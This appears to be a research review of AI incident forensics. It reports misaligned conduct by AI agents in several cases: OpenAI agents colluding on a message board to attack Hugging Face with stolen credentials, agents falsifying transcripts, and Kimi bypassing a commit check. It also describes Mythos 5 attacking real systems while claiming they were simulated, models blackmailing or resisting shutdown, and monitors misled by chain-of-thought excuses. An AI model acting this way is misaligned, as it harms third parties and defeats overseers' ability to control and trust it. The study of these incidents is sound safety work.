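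The findings changed considerably. After the first visit, METR wrote in its draft that the investigators could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, they knew that agents had cooperated but were still very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. With the wider set, they could follow projects that passed from agent to agent over several days. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was usually the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They had mistaken it for a stage in a joint project. And they learned that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

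### Putting events in order

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. Agents sometimes saw the real time in a tool's reply, for instance after checking the computer's date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 40 steps later, 14:20, the investigators would date the tenth step to 14:05.

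The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. METR reports a median error of about 12 seconds over some 139,000 trials, with 99.8% of estimates within five minutes and a largest error of about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so most trials had a close neighbour. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. This is accurate enough for the following sequence, but not always for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

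| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent stuck on an impossible task sets up the main message board |
| 9 July, morning | Agents take over another company's customer's cloud sandbox, which later serves as a base for the attack |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posts them on the board |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose files |
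| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped on 12 July, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The reason matters because the attack had slowed before Hugging Face cut off access, and a reader who saw only the last line of the table might give Hugging Face's response too much credit.

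### Linking actions to agents

Agents on the board used names they had made up, which were usually consistent but not always reliable. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another, and some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. To establish who had written a message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that posted it.

The investigators also traced which agents had read each message, since a message could only influence agents that saw it. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with the same coordinator. The surrounding reasoning helped them understand the messages, which were often strings of abbreviations that meant little out of context.

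This work produced a database of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, well above the total on the board. The investigators think most of the excess came from posts that agents tried but failed to make. They built the database from the transcripts they had, so they can't use it to detect missing ones.

### Checking for missing transcripts

To find missing transcripts, the investigators had to start from the board, which OpenAI had exported separately. On the third visit, they randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search the whole transcript collection for the action that wrote each one. The appendix to METR's report lists the results.

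| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message appeared | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably posted the message, but not when the script did so | 1 |
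| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101 instead of the expected 100. According to METR's text, the search found the action for 93 messages and only the agent for six more, which would leave one untraced. One of the smaller rows is probably too high by one, or one message appears twice.

How far can anyone generalise from 100 messages? The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range of plausible values for the whole board. If p is the proportion found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

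(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 93 out of 100, the interval runs from 86.3% to 96.6%. If the sample really contained 101 messages, it runs from 85.1% to 95.9%. METR concludes that its transcripts capture "a bit over 90%" of activity on the board, which is consistent with the sample, but so is a figure in the high eighties. For the 99 messages with a known or likely author, the interval is 94.6% to 99.8%. METR's statement that its agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity is therefore a fair best estimate, but based on the sample alone, the true figure could be slightly below 95%.

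The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the AI agent matched messages to authors correctly. It also describes coverage of messages rather than agents. Busy agents wrote far more messages than quiet ones, so a collection could include the agents that wrote 99% of messages and still lack many that posted once or twice. Agents also communicated outside the main board, though OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of their unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. METR found this figure plausible but did not check it closely.

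Both missed messages from the erased period came from the same agent. In its chain of thought, the agent mentioned finding messages that it didn't remember sending. The reset had wiped its memory along with its transcript.

### Falsified records

An available transcript can still be inaccurate. The falsified tool calls, all of them small tests, appeared in at least 96 transcripts. The agents said they were trying to deceive a scorer they imagined, and METR found no sign that they were trying to mislead human investigators, but the effect on the evidence is the same whatever their intent.

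The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of falsification entirely. METR argues that large-scale falsification is unlikely, since agents would probably have worked up to it and left intermediate cases behind. That's plausible for the period METR studied, but it applies less to the days after 13 July, when agents gained wider access to OpenAI's systems.

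### What Hugging Face's own logs showed

Investigators can test a doubtful transcript against records held elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes how the company reconstructed the break-in from more than 17,000 logged events. The company worked out how the attackers got in, which credentials they touched, and which of their actions were decoys. It did this before OpenAI told it where the attack came from.

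A fuller reconstruction followed later in July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes its total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them (44%) on 11 July and about half as many on 12 July. METR worked from different records, and its transcripts and board messages show a similar pattern, with a peak on 11 July and a drop the next day.

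However, Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, so it relied in part on the attackers' own records.

Hugging Face couldn't identify the model behind the attack from its logs. When it first disclosed the attack, the company did not know whether the model was a commercial one that someone had manipulated or an openly available one. It also could not have learned from its logs about the message board inside OpenAI, where the agents discussed what they were doing and why.

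As a result, Hugging Face got the motive only partly right. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's inference that the agent thought Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and was trying to cheat. METR could compare this inference with the agents' chains of thought. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI classifier judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The difference still affects the remedy. Hiding the answers might have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers, but they already knew how to generate the flags.

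### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR's investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. The investigation included twelve searches across the full collection, each for a particular behaviour such as helping other agents or deceiving people. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

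Hugging Face also relied on AI agents and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation. Other investigators should expect the same problem and arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

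METR found its analysis agents much less reliable than human researchers. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' reports were long and hard to follow. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to take the conclusions on trust.

A further weakness was that GPT-5.6 Sol had also driven some of the attacking agents, so it was reading evidence about the conduct of its own copies and of a related model. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description to a private Hugging Face repository. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators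 asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR saw no clear case of an analysis agent lying, but doubts it would have caught one. The model had just helped other agents do things it knew were forbidden, and reading hundreds of transcripts about collusion might have made it more inclined to collude.

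These problems most weaken findings that something rarely happened. One search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did alert one. Another found that agents seldom wrote about evading human detection. Both results depend on how many cases the searches missed, and a sympathetic or dishonest reader would fail to report cases. To estimate the miss rate, investigators could hide known examples among the transcripts or have people read a random sample in full.

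They could also use a model from a different developer. OpenAI would then have had to show its raw chains of thought to a competitor's system or run an openly available model on its own machines. Hugging Face kept its data in-house by running an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, but at the time it could not rule out that the same model was behind the attack.

### Interviewing staff

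METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The conversations helped them understand how OpenAI had put the datasets together, including the keyword search used to find the first 285 transcripts. The researchers also gave them leads that they could not have got from the July transcripts. Several said that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the models followed requests from strangers on the board.

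The interviewees worked for the company under investigation, and METR could not verify some of what they said. Its report therefore uses phrases such as "OpenAI stated" and "OpenAI attested" to separate the company's claims from METR's own findings. Other investigators could usefully do the same.

Interviews are also the natural way to examine human decisions. OpenAI's report records that on-call staff let the test run continue on 27 June, but not what they knew or what they thought the message board was. METR's agreed scope did not include OpenAI's safeguards or response.

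### Stating the causes

Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to harm. Their categories fit much of the evidence from the Hugging Face incident.

The evidence is strongest for the contextual factors. Many of the tasks were impossible, and Artifactory did not isolate its users from one another. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, some with budgets that could last for days. METR could use the chains of thought to follow individual agents from an unsolvable task to the message board and then to the attack.

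The evidence for system factors comes mainly from OpenAI and its staff. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. The training to collaborate and access to a message board during training also plausibly contributed, but METR could not investigate either.

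The agents made at least one clear cognitive error. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. Without this error, they could have submitted their flags and received full marks, and they would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

But the agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors to include pursuing a goal that nobody wanted, so the category covers both a false belief about the scorer and a knowing violation. These call for different remedies, so investigators should record separately what the agent believed and whether it knew it was breaking the rules.

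The framework also has no obvious place for decisions by the people in charge, such as letting the run continue on 27 June or restarting the tests on 7 July. The aviation scheme that inspired it has levels for supervision and organisational influences, which an investigator of an AI incident could add back.

Investigators could test some causal claims further using records alone, without running the model again. METR's transcripts all come from agents that used the message board, so METR can't tell from them how many agents with impossible tasks never used it. OpenAI could sample the tens of thousands of other runs and compare how often agents with solvable and unsolvable tasks used the board. A large difference would strengthen the case that impossible tasks contributed.

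### What the records leave open

Even a complete set of records might not explain why the model was disposed to act as it did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few held back, including one that described the attack as malicious activity and decided to avoid it. These agents were mostly copies of the same model with access to the same board. The transcripts record their different choices but don't establish what caused them, and the reasons an agent wrote down may not be the ones that led to its choice.

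Several explanations fit the records equally well. Training may have rewarded persistence so strongly that the model kept going when it should have stopped. The model may have learned to treat requests from other agents as instructions. Or it may have followed rules only while it could see a legitimate way to succeed.

A developer with every record can face the same difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company knew exactly what it had changed, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. To find out which of the changes in a log mattered, developers would have to compare versions of the model with and without them.

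## Testing why the model acted by running it again

Two explanations of an agent's behaviour often differ only in what they predict the agent would have done if one fact had been different. An examiner can test these predictions by resampling, which means editing that fact in the transcript, rerunning the model repeatedly, and counting how often it still takes the harmful action.

### Why one action fits several motives

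*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment from a mistake by what the system knew. The same action can follow from very different states of knowledge. In three of the post's ten cases, the obvious reading is far from the better one.

In one experiment, models working through maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the behaviour came from ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

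In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the real ones contained planted, defamatory material about Anthropic, its developer. The model took the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. An examiner who considered only "deceptive" and "incompetent" as explanations would have missed the right one.

In the third case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test in which it faced deletion. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction therefore explains most of the blackmail, but the remaining rate is still high.

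A benign explanation can also be incomplete when the behaviour disappears completely. The shutdown result shows that the models resisted only when the instruction was ambiguous, but a model with a weak preference for carrying on might also resist only then.

The word "knew" may not have a clear meaning when applied to a language model. The post, drawing on the researcher Jack Lindsey, notes that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another, or that one part of its network may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. To avoid this problem, the post treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many situations. Experiments can test a proposed motive, because a factor that really explains the behaviour should predict what the model does when the situation changes.

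### The steps of a test

The post announces a research paper, *Model Incrimination*, whose protocol has two stages. Examiners read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then alter the environment to test them. In practice the work breaks down further:

1. Write down the rival explanations, after reading many runs by hand.
2. Find a prediction on which they disagree. If an agent attacked a company because it thought the company was fictional, it should stop on learning otherwise. If it didn't care, it should carry on.
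3. Choose where to restart, usually just before the decision. In a very long transcript, examiners can restart from several points and narrow down the turn that made the harmful action likely.
4. Change one piece of evidence, and keep an unedited version as a baseline.
5. Sample many continuations of each version. Some tests cover only the next action. Others run for many turns, with a second model inventing the replies that live tools would have given.
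6. Grade every continuation by the same definition of harm and compare the rates.

The fifth step is necessary because a model's output involves randomness. Earlier work that Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Reruns can only show how often the model takes a given action in a given situation.

The number of runs determines how small a difference the test can detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates in two conditions with n runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n). For rates near 50%, the 95% margin is about 28 percentage points with 25 runs per condition and about 7 with 400. A test with few runs can therefore find a decisive cause but will miss one that only contributed to the action.

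The fourth step is harder than it sounds because an edit may remove only part of the evidence or change something else along with it. For example, an examiner who deletes a warning also makes the prompt shorter and perhaps less formal.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The post describes one investigation from the paper. For a small coding task, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add a check for type errors (code that uses the wrong kind of data) that runs whenever someone commits a change, then add a marker file and commit it. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. In its chain of thought, it often wrote that the fixes would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its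 own approach was more proper than the user's.

The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the job. If it was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there are fewer errors to fix, and its rate of cheating did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it believed that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did, which is good evidence against a misunderstanding. The evidence that it was avoiding effort is a little weaker, because fewer errors also make the job easier, so a model that doubted it could finish might behave the same way.

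Next the investigators looked for signs that the model knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. If the model knew, it should choose the narrow review more often after using the workaround than after doing the job properly, but the investigators never saw this.

They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that they could easily be wrong. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, found the review option confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it. The last possibility matters because a model that knowingly breaks an instruction without hiding it is still misaligned by the post's definition, so a test for concealment can't rule out misalignment.

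The post advises examiners to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have shown that the test would have detected the motive if it were there. They could show this by running the same review test on a model deliberately trained to hide its shortcuts.

### When several causes combine

Changing one thing at a time can hide causes that work together. Singh and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a later model, a fundraising email to improve. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem to investors in 65% of runs.

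Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane brought the rate to zero, so the material as a whole was the trigger. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%. Other single changes, such as removing the legal concerns, lowered it by at most about 10 points. The rate came close to zero (about 3%) only when the researchers removed several reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% after other reasons had been removed. That drop is too small to be strong evidence, but it illustrates how a strong cause can mask a weak one.

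The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to why it acted. It endorsed many motives at once, and the ethical concerns that had the largest effect were not the ones it mentioned most. The recipient also mattered in a way that ethics alone doesn't explain. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, addressed the same difficulty more systematically. It varied 12 features of a test environment independently, ran several models on many combinations, and estimated statistically how much each feature contributed to unsanctioned behaviour. An incident examiner will rarely be able to run that many combinations, but could at least test the two or three most likely causes together as well as separately.

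### What stopped Claude Mythos 5, and what didn't

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports the most detailed published tests of a real incident. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test like ExploitGym. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database.

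The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. If it sincerely believed this on reasonable grounds, the attack looks like a mistake. The examiners set out to test whether it did.

The first test showed that Mythos 5 could usually recognise evidence of a real system, but had rarely done so during the task. Separate copies of the model were shown each tool output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning treated the output as real for only about 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72%, and didn't address the matter for the other 27%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among actions where the original took a side, it chose "real" less than 2% of the time.

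The examiners then restarted the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. They added details such as genuine-looking certificate information to make the environment look more real, or fake-looking ones to make it look less real, and sampled five turns. With the realistic cues at action 67, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it kept acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs regardless of the cues. At action 58, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%.

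When the examiners made a stronger edit, inserting a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

These results rule out the simplest version of each explanation. If the model had sincerely been weighing the evidence, an 80-point swing in what it wrote should have had some effect on what it did. The blunt line should have made no difference if the model hadn't cared at all whether its targets were real. Anthropic settled on two faults: biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Because a system can avoid knowing something it is fully able to know, neither fault fits neatly under "mistake" or "misalignment".

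Another test concerned instructions. The examiners added a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override the instruction. The experiment can't distinguish this from an effect of distance, since a reminder three turns back is also further from the end of the text. Inserting neutral text of the same length would help distinguish the two. Under either explanation, a scope rule stated once at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns may have little effect by the end.

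### Asking the model about its own actions

Examiners can also stop a transcript partway, insert a question from a human and sample the answers. Anthropic did this at several points in the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on the PyPI plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged the possibility. That share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

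The answers jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction, when the system replaced the model's long history with a summary. The outside world is unlikely to have looked more real at that moment, so something in the accumulated text had been shaping the answers, and the summary removed part of it.

When the model acknowledged that its actions might cause real harm, the examiners also asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took that back and answered that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

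Wording strongly affects the answers. A general question such as "What's going on?" often brought a different response from a pointed one about the internet. Acknowledgements of harm rose from 13% to 27% when the examiners described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model holds back its concerns when it addresses humans, but the offer of privacy may itself invite a confession. Anthropic's interpretability results weakly support the first explanation.

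### Similar incidents with different causes

The same tests gave different results for two other Claude models that had attacked real systems in similar exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 had come across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It acknowledged in its chain of thought that the company was real, but attacked anyway and deleted a user's account.

The model acted against the company in 69% of runs, and adding a domain record that showed a long-established business made no real difference (about 67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read pages and data, which was harmless. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have been wrong about what it was permitted to do, whereas Mythos 5 had explained away signs that its targets were real. None of the original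 prompts said which systems were in scope, and clear rules about this would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack.

The other model was an internal research model whose target had automatically shut down after 24 hours. It searched for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company's name. An investigator reading only the transcript would give it credit for stopping. But when the examiners restarted it from that point and let it run for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time.

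If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The examiners then wrote the first words of the model's reasoning themselves, a technique called prefilling. The model always backed off after an opening that described the environment as real and always carried on after one that described it as simulated. A neutral opening gave 14%, so writing in the model's voice may have had some effect, though a small one compared with the content. Another edit gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. Restarted from the point where its target disappeared, the model used the command within four turns in every run, which suggests a simple remedy.

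### An independent replay in Britain

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident at UK AISI, where the researchers work. During another hacking exercise, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

The researchers had the model's history summarised just before it submitted the code, then edited this compaction summary. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account predated the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. At each of nine levels, they ran the model 25 times for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it what it thought.

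With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (Wilson interval 87% to 100%). When the researchers added a section headed with an order not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, interval 4% to 30%). Järviniemi and colleagues understandably stress those three runs. But the drop from 25 to three is the largest effect in the experiment, and it agrees with Anthropic's finding that blunt statements work where evidence doesn't.

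The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, which included submitting the malicious code. The model was therefore reading, in the same document, that the target was out of bounds and how to proceed against it. Some of its persistence may come from following the plan. The real system worked in a similar way, since long tasks depend on such summaries, but the list makes the 16 clarifications a weaker test of indifference to harm than they first appear.

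Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether new evidence could explain this, they had another model, Claude Opus 5, assess the tool outputs alone. It found that the outputs counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

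Five other models also continued the attack in situations where they said it would hurt a real person. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Starting again from scratch

A restarted run keeps everything the model did before the restart. If the model has already taken 60 actions toward a harmful plan, it may continue because of that plan rather than a general tendency to act that way. Full simulations avoid this by putting the model in a new scenario that resembles the incident, with a second model, the auditor, simulating the tools and people.

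In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios, each opening with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried this in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

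Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than its successors in both sets of simulations, which helps confirm that the incidents weren't flukes. The newer models misbehaved in a third of runs in one set and almost never in the other. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity. Its auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would give. Neither rate is a good guide to how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

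### Models that recognise the test

Singh and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, in which a model recognizes that its surroundings are artificial, from evaluation awareness, in which it works out what the examiners are measuring and may behave accordingly. Simulation awareness can make a model more reckless, because it predicts that nobody will get hurt, while evaluation awareness can make it more careful.

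Both affected the British tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the full simulations that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. The newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

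Awareness of being tested doesn't always change the result. In the fundraising test, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set in a fictional AI laboratory, where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 trials. It did so in seven of the 12 trials where it voiced a suspicion of being tested, and in four of the eight where it didn't. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial effect, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

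The Mythos 5 incidents are especially hard to test by rerunning because the model's excuse was that its targets were simulated. That was false during the incidents but is true in every safe rerun. Examiners could avoid this problem only by letting the model attack real systems again. The best available substitute is to compare conditions within the same simulation, so that both share the artificial setting. The tests with realism cues and scope reminders did this, so their results are more informative than the 82% figure.

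### Who grades the runs

Thousands of continuations are too many to read by hand, so models usually grade them. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, and algebra shows why. Suppose the true rate of harmful actions is p, and the grader catches a fraction s of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones. The measured rate is then sp + f(1 − p), and the measured difference between two conditions is (s − f)(p₁ − p₂). With s at 90% and f at 10%, true rates of 80% and 40% would be measured as 74% and 42%, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 32 but keep its direction.

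This holds only if the grader makes the same errors in both conditions. An edit that changes the model's reasoning may also change how convincing that reasoning is to the grader. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because talk of a simulation in the chain of thought led it to classify the activity as allowed. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

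The grader may also be judging copies of itself, as in METR's investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to classify the runs and play the simulated world. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge transcripts that included its own. Examiners can guard against this by having people check a sample and by grading actions separately from the reasons the model gave.

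## Examining weights, activations and training history

Rerunning a model shows which facts change its behavior, but it can't show how training led the model to respond to those facts, or whether its activations carried information that never appeared in its written reasoning. To study those questions, an examiner needs the weights, activations or training history.

### Confirming which model ran

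If someone recorded a hash of the weights at the time of the incident, the examiner can confirm an exact match. A mismatch is less informative because it could come from malicious retraining or a harmless change, such as storing the weights at lower precision.

A model's fingerprint stays similar when the model changes slightly. The examiner compares features that tend to survive such changes, such as patterns in the weights or answers to a fixed set of unusual prompts, and gets a similarity score. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite one such method, "model DNA", as a way to support claims that one model derives from another. This could help check whether someone replaced the approved model with a different one. It is less useful for identifying an exact version, since two models fine-tuned from the same base may have similar fingerprints but behave differently.

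When nobody recorded a hash, Schneider and Breitinger suggest estimating how likely each suspect model was to make the observed decisions, compared with other models. This is fairly direct for a language model, which assigns a probability to every piece of text it could write next. The examiner feeds the saved context to each candidate and adds up the log probabilities of the words that appeared. The candidate with the highest total is the best match. The method can mislead if the log omits the system prompt, or if the right model isn't among the candidates.

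A retrained copy of a model is a poor substitute for the original. Schneider and Breitinger point out that training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and that some hardware gives slightly different results each time.

### Recovering a deployed model and searching it for backdoors

Some models keep learning after deployment, so the developer's stored copy differs from the one that failed. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that recovers the deployed version from a copy of the machine's memory. AiP finds the object that represents the model in main memory and uses it to locate a description of each layer. It uses these descriptions to work out which parts of the graphics processor's memory hold which weights, then rebuilds the model on the examiner's machine. AiP exactly recovered all 30 test models, the largest of which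 had about 94 million weights.

The team demonstrated AiP with an imagined self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They further trained sign-recognition models on images, some containing a small visual trigger, to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when the trigger appears. They then compared two ways of finding it: AEVA, a black-box method, and Neural Cleanse, a white-box method that they could apply once AiP had recovered the weights.

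Neural Cleanse searches, for each answer the model can give, for the smallest change that would produce that answer when applied to almost any image. A backdoored answer needs a much smaller change than most others. The examiner gets a list of suspicious answers and a reconstruction of each trigger.

Neural Cleanse identified the backdoored answer in every poisoned model, while AEVA missed all of them and took 26 to 40 times as long. (The paper's text reports 32 correct detections, but its results list only 24 poisoned models and eight clean ones.) In four of the poisoned models, Neural Cleanse also flagged an answer that wasn't backdoored. The comparison covers only one white-box and one black-box method, so it doesn't prove that every black-box search would fail.

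Finding a backdoor doesn't show that it caused the crash. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the planted triggers even though it changed the model's answer only 1.3% of the time. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest photographing signs near the crash and showing the pictures to the recovered model, which would test whether a trigger was present and whether it worked.

Both methods are harder to apply to large language models. Neural Cleanse relies on a short list of possible answers, but a language model can write almost anything, and its trigger could be any phrase, date or topic. Memory forensics still works poorly on AI software in general, and size makes recovery harder still, since a model with 70 billion weights is about 750 times the size of the largest that AiP recovered. Most large language models don't learn between releases, so the developer's stored copy should be enough. Recovery from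 memory is more useful for devices that keep learning after deployment, or when the owner won't cooperate.

### Comparing weights and checkpoints

An examiner who has versions of a model from before and after a behaviour appeared can subtract the old weights from the new. The difference shows which parts changed and by how much. It can reveal an undeclared change, but rarely what the change does, because individual weights have no readable meaning.

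Comparing activations is often more informative. The examiner gives both versions the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent made this comparison for models before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. But Minder and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily read part of a model's activations, so a tendency that emerged gradually from a long and varied training run may be much harder to find this way.

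An examiner can also give the same behavioural test to a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared. This narrows the search for a cause to one stretch of training. The results can't identify the cause if the developer changed several things in that stretch, and a short test may miss rare behaviour.

### Reading activations

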